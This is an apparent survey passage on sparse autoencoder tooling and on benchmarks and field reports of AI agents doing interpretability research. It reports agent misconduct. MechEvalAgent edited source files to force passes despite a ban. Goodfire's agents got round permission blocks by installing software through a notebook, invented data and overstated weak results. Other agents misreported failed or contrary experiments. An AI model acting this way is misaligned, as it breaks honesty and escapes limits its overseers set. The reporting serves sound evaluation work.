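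Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete release. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, each at two sparsity settings. Four layers per model have a wider range of dictionaries, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs at these four layers for finding latents connected to a behaviour, and the transcoders for tracing circuits. It suggests considering the smaller transcoders for circuits, because analysing a large model can itself take a lot of compute.

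Newer models have far less coverage. For Gemma 4 31B, Neuronpedia's June list has one SAE, at layer 30, with about 131,000 latents. That may be enough to search for a concept, but not to study how a computation develops across layers. Circuit-tracing software has advanced faster than the dictionaries it depends on. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, report that circuit-tracer now works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, once the user writes a short mapping of its parts. But an attribution graph also needs a trained transcoder for every layer. Coverage of attention circuits is thinner still, since Neuronpedia offers graphs that include OpenMOSS's sparse attention units for only one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

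A released dictionary may also have been trained on the wrong kind of text for its model. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for chat-tuned models were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user messages, not on the models' own replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that the dictionaries lacked concepts specific to chat. They trained new SAEs entirely on chat data, and separately continued training the existing ones on a smaller amount. Both approaches improved results on their test by about the same margin. In some runs they also reinitialized a share of the latents, in case none were free to represent new concepts, but this made no significant difference. They recommend briefly continuing to train a general-text SAE on chat data, since this requires the least additional training.

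Nobody has released a dictionary for a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on a company's own data. The dictionary for the original model will still load and run, because the activations have the same length. A sensible first check is to compare its explained variance on the text of interest before and after fine-tuning. A large drop means the dictionary no longer fits, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it does, since a few missing concepts hardly affect the score.

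### Are cheaper methods good enough?

Some researchers question whether training an SAE is worthwhile when a linear probe might be enough. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses an activation to predict one property, such as whether a request is harmful. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,584 weights and a bias, while an SAE with 131,072 latents has 940 million weights. Training a probe requires labelled examples, but it doesn't involve shuffling petabytes of activations or dealing with dead latents.

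In 2025, Smith and colleagues compared probes that use a few SAE latents with probes that use the whole activation. The task was to detect harmful intent in types of prompts that the probes hadn't met in training. They thought SAEs might have an advantage here because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request), and tested on 3,850 from other datasets with other jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

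The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Continued training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so at least part of the gap arose because the SAE had discarded relevant information.

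Smith and colleagues say that this one task alone would not have changed their plans, but others had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

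Those who continue working on SAEs have a good reason for some uses, because an SAE can find things nobody thought to look for, while a probe can only find what its labels describe. Smith and colleagues discovered from their own SAEs that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets. They cleaned the data before comparing the SAEs with linear probes, which probably helped the probes too. However, the advantage is limited, since Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

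The SAEs in these tests may also have been badly trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low $L_0$ explains some of the disappointing results, especially in steering, because a latent that mixes several concepts pushes the model's activations in a direction that never occurs in practice. This is plausible, and a higher $L_0$ would also discard less information. But their main experiments compare SAEs with each other, so they show that SAE probing improves with a better $L_0$ but don't establish that it matches a linear probe. Repeating the harmful-intent test with $L_0$ near 200 would test this directly.

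The sparsity setting also doesn't seem to be the whole problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known concepts in a synthetic test, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered all 50 concepts in their own synthetic test at the right sparsity setting. The result evidently depends on how researchers construct the data. In 2026, SAELens added a benchmark with 16,000 synthetic concepts, which at least lets people test new designs on the same data.

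Work on SAEs has continued. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after making SAE research a lower priority, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new kind of SAE that averages over turns of a conversation. Others are looking for ways to explore models with fewer resources. *ICA Lens*, for example, uses independent component analysis, an older statistical method, to find directions without training a large dictionary.

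The evidence favours starting with a linear probe when the concept is known and labelled examples exist. A probe avoids most of the engineering in SAE training, though the researcher still has to read activations from the right place. For open-ended exploration, a released dictionary is the obvious first thing to try. Training a new dictionary makes most sense when no release covers the model and the question is still too vague for labels.

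### Who keeps the software working

A small group maintains much of this software. In late 2025 the SAELens README listed Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as its maintainers. By January 2026 Chanin and colleagues described SAELens as the library of Decode, the organization that also runs Neuronpedia, and Chanin as the library's active developer. Lin and Chanin reported a surge of outside contributions that July and named four contributors. Michael Hanna keeps circuit-tracer up to date.

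The funding appears to come from grants, donations and gifts of computing time. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, thanks the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode's *Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more* is a page for public donations. Modal, a cloud company, provided the compute for two of the new Qwen SAEs. None of these pages gives a budget.

Lin wrote in 2025 that the Neuronpedia team's engineering time limited how many research collaborations it could take on, which was one reason for opening the code to others. The limit was still visible at the next big release, Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind published the weights in December 2025, and the team was still uploading displays and labels for some of the models in late January.

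## Tests of AI agents on interpretability and research engineering

Few people maintain the shared software, so coding agents are an obvious source of extra labour. Most of the public tests from 2026 cover work done after a dictionary has been trained, such as finding latents, explaining parts of a model and checking the conclusions. The evidence on the earlier engineering is less direct, because it comes from other kinds of machine-learning code.

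### Finding a latent in a finished dictionary

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, job postings or weather forecasts, and had them look for the single latent that best represents it. The agents searched Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 latents each, applied to the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts at two layers. Ten agent configurations each attempted every task three times, for a total of 600 investigations.

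Through a supplied interface, an agent could send up to 64 of its own texts at once and either get back the latents that responded most strongly or measure the responses of particular candidate latents. For Portuguese, it might send Portuguese sentences, their Spanish translations and some English sentences about Portugal, then look for a latent that responds only to the Portuguese sentences. At the end, the agent submitted one latent.

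Tan and colleagues scored the choice on texts the agent hadn't seen, against a reference latent that they call the expert baseline:

- **Rank** depends on how high the latent comes among all 131,072 on texts that express the concept. If its average rank is $r$ and the reference latent's is $r_{\text{exp}}$, the score is $100 \times 2r_{\text{exp}}/(r + r_{\text{exp}})$, so equalling the reference gives 100.
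- **Selectivity** is how well the latent separates those texts from similar or unrelated ones. Complete separation gives 100 and chance gives 0.
- **Steering** is the effect of adding the latent's direction to the model's activations while it answers 20 instructions. GPT-4o rated how much of the concept appeared in each answer, from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over the better of two controls (no steering and a random direction), as a percentage of the full scale.

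The overall score is the average of the three. These are the results for six of the ten configurations:

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
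| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are too close to separate, since their overall scores vary by up to 2.2 points between runs. All the agents scored fairly close to the reference on selectivity, but even the best steering score was little more than half the reference's. Tan and colleagues emphasize steering, though rank contributes almost as much to the overall gap. Kimi K3 was 26 points behind on rank and 27 on steering.

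The gap probably overstates how much better an expert would do. Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts when they chose the reference latents, so the reference's near-perfect selectivity is partly a result of how they chose them. The rank score is also harsh. In one investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.75 against 85.00). The latent's average rank was 643, in the top half percent of the dictionary, but the reference's was 13. Sol got 4 points for rank and scored 64 overall against the reference's 95, although either latent would have been suitable for steering.

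Steering scores can also be misleading, because they don't fall when the answers become incoherent. For real-estate listings, three of the agents chose the same latent in seven of their nine runs. That latent scored 90 on steering, compared with the reference's 39, but about a third of the steered answers were incoherent.

### Good searches and misread results

Claude Opus 5 found the reference latent in 57 of its 60 investigations but submitted it in only 25. In 27 others, it tested the reference and chose a different latent. Claude Sonnet 5 found the reference in 54 investigations, submitted it in 24 and never tested it directly in 21. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the reference isn't always the best latent. Still, finding the reference in a dictionary of 131,072 latents was clearly easier than choosing which latent to submit.

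Agents sometimes submitted latents despite contrary evidence from their own tests. In one Portuguese investigation, Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but the latent it submitted activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with that latent produced no Portuguese, and the submission scored 14 overall. GLM-5.2, looking for a latent for clinical symptoms, tested its candidate on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms. The latent activated at 70.25, which suggests that it responds to the format of clinical notes, but GLM-5.2 called the response negligible in its report and submitted the latent.

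The same agents could also reason well from such tests. Opus 5 was looking for a latent for cats and found one that had an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat. It then tested the latent on "Copycat killer" (activation 44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it in favour of the reference latent. The agents can therefore design good controls, but they don't reliably act on the results.

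More searching didn't help much. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the most requests but came sixth. Kimi K3 came first with about 39 different texts per investigation, a third as many as Sol.

None of these agents trained anything. They received a finished SAE, attached to the right layer, and an interface that handled the model for them, so they could not make most of the mistakes that spoil a training run. Their misreading of results is still relevant to SAE training, which also produces numbers that need interpreting. For example, a share of dead latents may be harmless or may mean that the activations need centring.

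In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave agents direct access to TransformerLens and SAELens, again with existing SAEs. One agent found candidate latents, and another improved their explanations by writing texts that should and shouldn't activate the latents. One latent was initially labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the second agent worked out that the main feature of the activating texts was their informal French.

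The experiment compared each latent's initial explanation with up to four revised ones. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone don't show that the revisions helped, because if all five explanations were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time. Comparing the initial explanation with only the final one would be a fairer test.

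### Agents that write their own experiments

Agents can fail in more ways when they have to write the code. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested this on circuits, which are sets of attention heads and MLPs that together carry out a task inside a model.

The test used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. These programs supply the right answers for all 163 components. The agent received the circuit's location and five input-output examples. It had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the task.

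In Khan and colleagues' system, HyVE, an agent studies one component at a time. The agent writes code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, then writes an experiment that changes the component's activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. If the hypothesis fails, the agent can propose another, up to three in total. At each stage it gets up to five attempts to produce working code.

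| Model | Correct roles | Correct tasks | Code runs without an error | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

(Two people rated the test plans, for 17 of the components.)

GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code crashed. The causes were familiar: wrong tensor shapes, misuse of TransformerLens functions, and off-by-one positions caused by the beginning-of-text token. Newer models probably crash less often. But the code column records only whether the code ran, and much of the trouble in SAE training comes from code that runs but gives wrong results. For example, an off-by-one position doesn't always cause a crash, and may instead return the neighbouring token's activation.

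Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model but without their prescribed steps. It identified just as many tasks correctly, so the final answers alone would not have revealed that it tested its explanation by changing activations in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model under study.

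Results on these small transformers didn't transfer well to a real language model. Khan and colleagues tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks in the main test, got one right and seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as necessary because its activity matched the answer, even when removing it made little difference. One circuit is a small sample, but this reversal is a reason for caution when choosing an agent from a benchmark.

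### Answers the agent may already know

Khan and colleagues used artificial circuits partly in response to a criticism in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). Haklay and colleagues built a similar agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuit analyses that human researchers had published. The agent's explanations looked competitive with the experts', but when Haklay and colleagues examined the results more closely, they found three reasons to doubt the comparison.

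The published answer used to grade an agent can be wrong. Earlier researchers had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so simply comparing its answer with the published one would have counted against it. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

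The comparison also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component and designed sensible new prompts to test its ideas, but a much simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step scored about the same.

The most serious problem is that the agent may recall an answer instead of deriving it from experiments. One of the six circuits is the well-known one that enables GPT-2 to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude could list the attention heads in this circuit and their roles without running an experiment, but it never mentioned recognizing the task during the test. To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues replaced part of each result with random values. The explanations got much worse only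 when more than 70% of the result was random. This suggests that the agent used the evidence, but it doesn't show how much memory helped when less of the result was random.

These problems also apply to *SAEScientist-Bench*. Tan and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, but Neuronpedia had published latents for these dictionaries long before, so an agent could in principle remember some. They also use only one reference latent per concept, though they partly compensate by measuring selectivity and steering directly.

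An SAE training test would face the same risk. An agent asked to reproduce Gemma Scope's training could recall the published settings without understanding why they work, and this would become apparent only when it trained SAEs on a model that needs different settings.

### Checking the research by running it

If final answers are a poor guide, evaluators can rerun the work instead. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent built on Claude Code to do this. It reads a project's plan, code, data and report, reruns the experiments, and uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for other models or data.

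They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent had replicated a published finding; in ten, an agent had worked on an open question; and ten were human researchers' own repositories. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one problem in the link between evidence and conclusions.

Several problems in the agents' work would be hard to find by reading their reports. One agent measured how well its circuit matched the model and reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis, although the circuit it had isolated retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning its output leaned slightly towards the wrong answer.

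The human researchers' repositories had similar faults. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments in the paper, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open.

Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. Overall, its judgments agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could only read the report or couldn't run the code. The 51 extra problems are harder to interpret because some come from different readings of the checklist, and because MechEvalAgent marked an item as failed if any of three runs failed it, which raises the count. The authors rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system.

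MechEvalAgent was much faster than the human checkers, who needed 2.2 hours per project on average. It usually took under 30 minutes for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones. But in early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues added stricter access controls, but it still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly.

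This approach would suit many parts of SAE engineering, because a second agent following the written plan could notice that the code skips a normalization step or uses less data than it should. It is less suited to checking a whole training run, because a rerun takes as much compute as the original and changing only the random seed can produce mostly different latents. The checker would need the original seed and data order, or would have to limit itself to the parts with a definite right answer, such as the shuffle and the hooks.

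### Engineering for unpublished research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on research engineering more broadly. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no agent could look up or remember the answer. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

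The agents did all the engineering the research needed. They set up rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. When a new result seemed to reverse an agent's main finding, the agent checked its statistics and found an error. People had to repair one bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, and helped with logistics such as credentials. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

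The research was poor. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviews repeatedly pointed out the weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, went similarly.

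The sample is tiny and the graders knew an AI had written the papers, so the exact scores are weak evidence. The contrast between engineering and judgment is more convincing because it appeared in every main run and the graders' complaints were specific.

How much of this carries over to SAEs depends on the size of the project. On this evidence, an agent can do most of the engineering involved in training a modest SAE with SAELens, which consists of installing libraries, renting a GPU, fixing the environment and running many configurations. But the experiments Kirgis and colleagues describe used at most three A100s at a time. An SAE project of that size doesn't need a distributed shuffle or a dictionary split across machines, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could build either.

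The agents' habit of settling questions with quick, small tests would also be a particular problem here. Dead latents, for example, can be almost absent from a small dictionary but widespread in a large one, so an agent that tested only the small one could wrongly conclude that the large one would have few.

### Fast code on many GPUs

Tests in which agents write faster or more parallel code are closer to the work of training large dictionaries. The closest is *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which includes tasks where agents write machine-learning code that runs on several GPUs and must program the data exchange between them with RCCL, AMD's communication library. The benchmark measures each program on 1 to 16 GPUs across four machines and compares it with PyTorch on one GPU and with PyTorch's distributed version.

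Some agents can evidently write efficient communication code, but a user can't assume that any given model can. With hints about RCCL, 8 of 11 programs by Qwen3.8-27B beat PyTorch's distributed version on 16 GPUs, with a geometric mean speed of 1.56 times PyTorch's. Programs by two other models, OSS-120B and Kimi-K2.7, ran at only 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed. The models also differed considerably in which machine-learning tasks were hard for them, so success on one task only weakly predicts success on another.

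This is similar to the exchange of partial outputs in feature sharding, which is one part of training a large dictionary. A real training run adds problems that a speed test leaves out. Activations have to load from disk fast enough, a crashed machine has to rejoin without losing progress, and someone has to watch for dying latents over many hours.

*TensorBench* (2026) is a more distant comparison, though its agents had to change an unfamiliar codebase, as someone adding a hook to vLLM would. It gave seven agents two hours per task to work on a framework that compiles tensor operations, and judged success with a test suite. The weakest agent passed 22.1% of the tasks and the best passed 64.8%.

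Agents do better when they can keep improving a single number. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project in which agents beat the human baseline at making a small language model train faster. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* reports on a similar task, speeding up training code, but there the company is reporting on its own model. OpenAI claimed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this work.

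Parts of SAE engineering fit this pattern well. A sparse kernel has to give the same output as the dense calculation, only faster, so an agent can try hundreds of versions and keep the fastest correct one. Dictionary quality is much harder to optimize this way. Chanin's audit found that most SAEBench metrics can't distinguish between similar SAEs, so an agent that kept the highest-scoring version would often be choosing one that scored well because of its random seed.

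None of these tests has an agent build or repair dictionary training across many devices. The closest evidence on real SAE work comes from users' accounts, such as Chanin's overnight experiment and Goodfire's lessons from its own agents. A controlled test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take a working library and introduce faults that don't stop the run, such as a hook on the wrong side of a normalization step, text sorted by source, or a loader that gives each GPU different tokens when feature sharding needs the same ones. The agent would have to find out whether anything was wrong, without knowing how many faults there were. A small dictionary on two GPUs would be enough to test all three faults.

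## Reports from teams that use agents, and the engineers they still hire

Some researchers have published accounts of using agents in their own work. These accounts are less controlled than the benchmarks, but their tasks are closer to SAE training. The most detailed is *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026). In March 2026, Chanin left a coding agent running overnight to look for better SAE designs.

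### An overnight search for better SAEs

The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, had to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin helped create. The benchmark generates artificial activations from about 16,000 known concepts, some of which overlap, occur together or form hierarchies. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of concepts, because Chanin thinks this is almost certainly true of SAEs on real language models.

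The main score treats latents as detectors of concepts. Precision $P$ is the share of a latent's activations where the concept is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's appearances that activate the latent. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best design Chanin and his co-authors had tested scored 0.88, while a logistic regression probe, which learns from the correct answers, scored 0.97. The best SAE got 0.78 on a second score, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true ones.

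Training one SAE takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU. Claude Code worked in repeated "research sprints", each time choosing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment and writing a report. Chanin steered it by editing a list of ideas in a task file. By morning the F1 score was 0.95, and after another day with occasional input from Chanin it was 0.97. The direction score rose to 0.84. This closed about two-thirds of the gap to the score of about 0.87 that Chanin got when he trained a decoder on the true concept strengths.

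The starting point was a Matryoshka SAE. This design puts its latents in order and trains the first 128, the first 512 and so on to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which pushes common concepts towards the front. Five changes account for the improvement:

| Change | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling $k$ | Starts with more active latents and lowers the number during training | An option in Chanin's code that the agent tried unprompted |
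| Separated levels | Stops the errors of intermediate groups from changing the latents in smaller groups | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from him |
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first choice of latents once | The agent |
| TERM loss | Gives more weight to activations with large errors | The agent |
| Sorting by frequency | Reorders latents by how often they activate | Chanin |

The agent found both of its own ideas in papers online, after Chanin told it to spend time on related fields. He calls the improvement from the TERM loss very minor. A commenter pointed out that Llama Scope had already used the falling $k$. The agent's main contribution was therefore the LISTA encoder.

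### How the LISTA encoder works

An ordinary encoder scores each latent separately and, unlike older sparse-coding methods, never compares the result with the activation. The Iterative Shrinkage and Thresholding Algorithm (ISTA), one of these older methods, makes an initial guess, measures the reconstruction error, adjusts the guess and repeats. LISTA, from the 2010 paper *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, trains a network to approximate ISTA's answer in a few steps.

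The agent's version adds one such correction to a BatchTopK SAE:

$$z_0 = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a_0 = \text{BatchTopK}(z_0)$$

$$r = (x - b_{\text{dec}}) - W_{\text{dec}}\,a_0, \qquad z_1 = z_0 + \eta\, W_{\text{enc}}\,r, \qquad a_1 = \text{BatchTopK}(z_1)$$

Here $r$ is the part of the activation that the first guess misses, and $\eta = 0.3$ sets the size of the correction.

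Suppose concept A points along $(1, 0)$ and concept B along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder uses the same directions, and the biases are zero. A token contains only A, so $x = (1, 0)$. The encoder gives latent A a value of 1 and latent B a value of 0.6, because the two directions overlap. If both latents stay active, the reconstruction is $(1.36, 0.48)$ and the error is $(-0.36, -0.48)$. The correction lowers A from 1 to about 0.89 and B from 0.6 to 0.42. B loses 30% of its value and A only 11%, so B is more likely to be replaced by a latent that represents something real.

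Chanin hadn't heard of LISTA and writes that he wouldn't have thought of the idea, though he suspects it would be obvious to someone who knew both fields. A commenter replied that SAE researchers knew of such older algorithms in 2024, and that their own team had used a related one.

Chanin reports that a single correction worked best, and that with more than three, the SAE reconstructed activations better but followed the true concepts less closely. He attributes this to overfitting, but his published pseudo-code suggests another possible cause. It never resets the error between corrections, so a second correction would subtract the new reconstruction from the remaining error instead of from the original activation. With one correction this makes no difference. The pseudo-code may simplify the real program, but if the program does the same, the runs with several corrections weren't testing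 LISTA.

Chanin did catch another of the agent's mistakes. In one sprint, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but the agent confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug and repeated the sprint only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. He describes such overconfidence as a general tendency. He also had to push the agent towards new ideas, because it kept building on the first ones that worked.

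### Were the gains noise?

One commenter objected that many gains of this kind are probably noise, because an agent can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever happens to score best. The commenter had used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, to automate research on probes, and attributed a large early improvement in that project to "climbing randomness". The project's team reported its main results on data held out from the search. The commenter also cited an automated search by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the last "improvement" was a different random seed.

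Luck alone probably doesn't explain Chanin's result. One GPU could finish about 100 training runs in the time he describes. If 100 variants were equally good, the best would score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. For chance to produce the whole rise of 0.09, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 0.036, which would make the benchmark of little use for comparing designs. Chanin doesn't report how much the score varies between runs. Luck could still account for the smaller changes, such as the TERM loss.

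A more likely problem, which Chanin himself suspects, is that the changes suit this particular benchmark. He agreed with the commenter that much of what such searches find is noise, probably including some of his own results, but argued that a search is worthwhile even if 90% of its output is noise, provided the rest contains a real insight. That makes sense for someone collecting ideas, but someone who wants an agent to choose settings for a large training run needs to know which 10% to trust.

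Another commenter had given Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier and reached an F1 score of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off the roughly one third of active latents that don't help the reconstruction. This score is higher than the probe's, so the probe's score isn't the upper limit Chanin thought it was. A second success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but doesn't show that either method works on other data.

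### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin tried to confirm the improvements on real language models with SAEBench, but the results were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to fail at $\eta = 0.3$, and with smaller corrections he couldn't separate its effect from noise. He is almost certain that sorting by frequency helps, but says proving it would require training many more SAEs. Some of the benchmark's scores also moved in opposite directions.

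He estimates that testing one change properly can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute, because it requires several seeds and several sparsity levels. For example, comparing two designs with five seeds and six sparsity levels means training 60 SAEs. If each took eight GPU-hours to train and evaluate, at $2 per hour, the comparison would cost $960. A 20-minute synthetic run would cost about 67 cents at the same price. An agent can therefore try hundreds of wrong ideas on the synthetic benchmark, but testing a few on a real model would use up an independent researcher's budget.

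Chanin doubts that the agent would have done as well training SAEs on language models and evaluating them with SAEBench. The synthetic task had a clear score and quick feedback, and removed most of the engineering. The agent didn't have to read activations from a language model or store them on disk, and every dictionary fit on one GPU.

The experiment did save Chanin the work of starting and checking runs, which is common in SAE work. He finds it hard to concentrate when he has to start a run and check it an hour later, whereas the agent started the next one as soon as it could. That benefit should carry over to real training runs, even if the search for new designs doesn't.

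### Goodfire's experience with research agents

Goodfire gave its agents a wider range of tasks. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of the company's work with agents, including one called Scribe. It distinguishes developer agents, which produce software, from experimenter agents, which produce conclusions. It argues that most existing agents are better suited to producing software because public code provides more training data than public records of experiments, more customers want software, and most benchmarks test software development.

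SAE engineering involves both jobs. Writing a shuffle is development, while deciding whether a training run has failed is closer to an experiment.

Goodfire's main practical advice is to let agents work in a Jupyter notebook, a document that runs code in separate cells and keeps the results in memory. Loading a large model can take minutes, and an agent that uses ordinary scripts has to load it again after even a trivial error. In a notebook, the agent can correct one cell and continue. Notebooks also keep code, figures and explanations together. Without them, Goodfire's agents left behind series of nearly identical scripts with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`.

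The notebook also gave agents a way around security settings. Goodfire saw agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked by their permissions, and then install it through the notebook. A team that lets agents near valuable model weights would need to isolate the notebook itself.

In an early test, the researchers gave Scribe a genome model called Evo 2, a trained SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and told it to find interesting latents. The latents it found included one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA. The result shows that the agent could operate the tools. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because the SAE was already trained and Goodfire and its collaborators had already described the ribosomal RNA latent in a preprint.

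Goodfire describes three ways in which its agents were too optimistic:

- **Shortcutting** means cutting corners to finish a task. An agent that couldn't download a dataset, for example, might invent data and plot the trend it expected.
- **P-hacking** means presenting weak results as good ones, such as calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" or highlighting the one input in 100 that worked.
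- **"Eureka"-ing** means taking a bug for a breakthrough, such as accepting 100% accuracy without suspicion.

The third mistake can happen in many ways in an SAE project, such as trusting a near-perfect explained variance that comes from massive activations. Chanin's agent made the opposite error when it mistook a bug for a failed idea. That error is harder to notice because nobody is surprised when an idea fails.

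To catch such errors, Goodfire had a second agent criticize finished experiments and sometimes interrupt an agent while it was working. In one session, GPT-5 found a mistake in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Both models are now old, and Goodfire expected better ones to eliminate many of these problems. But when Tan and colleagues evaluated Claude Opus 5, it still submitted latents despite evidence against them from its own tests.

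Human review was the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire's agents could usefully run. The company distinguishes a shallow backlog of unread experiment reports, which researchers can carry on without, from a deep backlog of unread software, which leaves a team dependent on agents to change code it doesn't understand. Much of SAE engineering belongs to the deep kind. If an agent writes the code that collects activations and nobody reviews it, one mistake can affect every dictionary trained on those activations.

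### Selling the agent together with the infrastructure

By August 2026 Goodfire was selling a research agent, Silico, for $1,000 a month. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the agent had started as an internal tool and that he wants researchers to do in days what used to take months. He didn't give measurements to support this.

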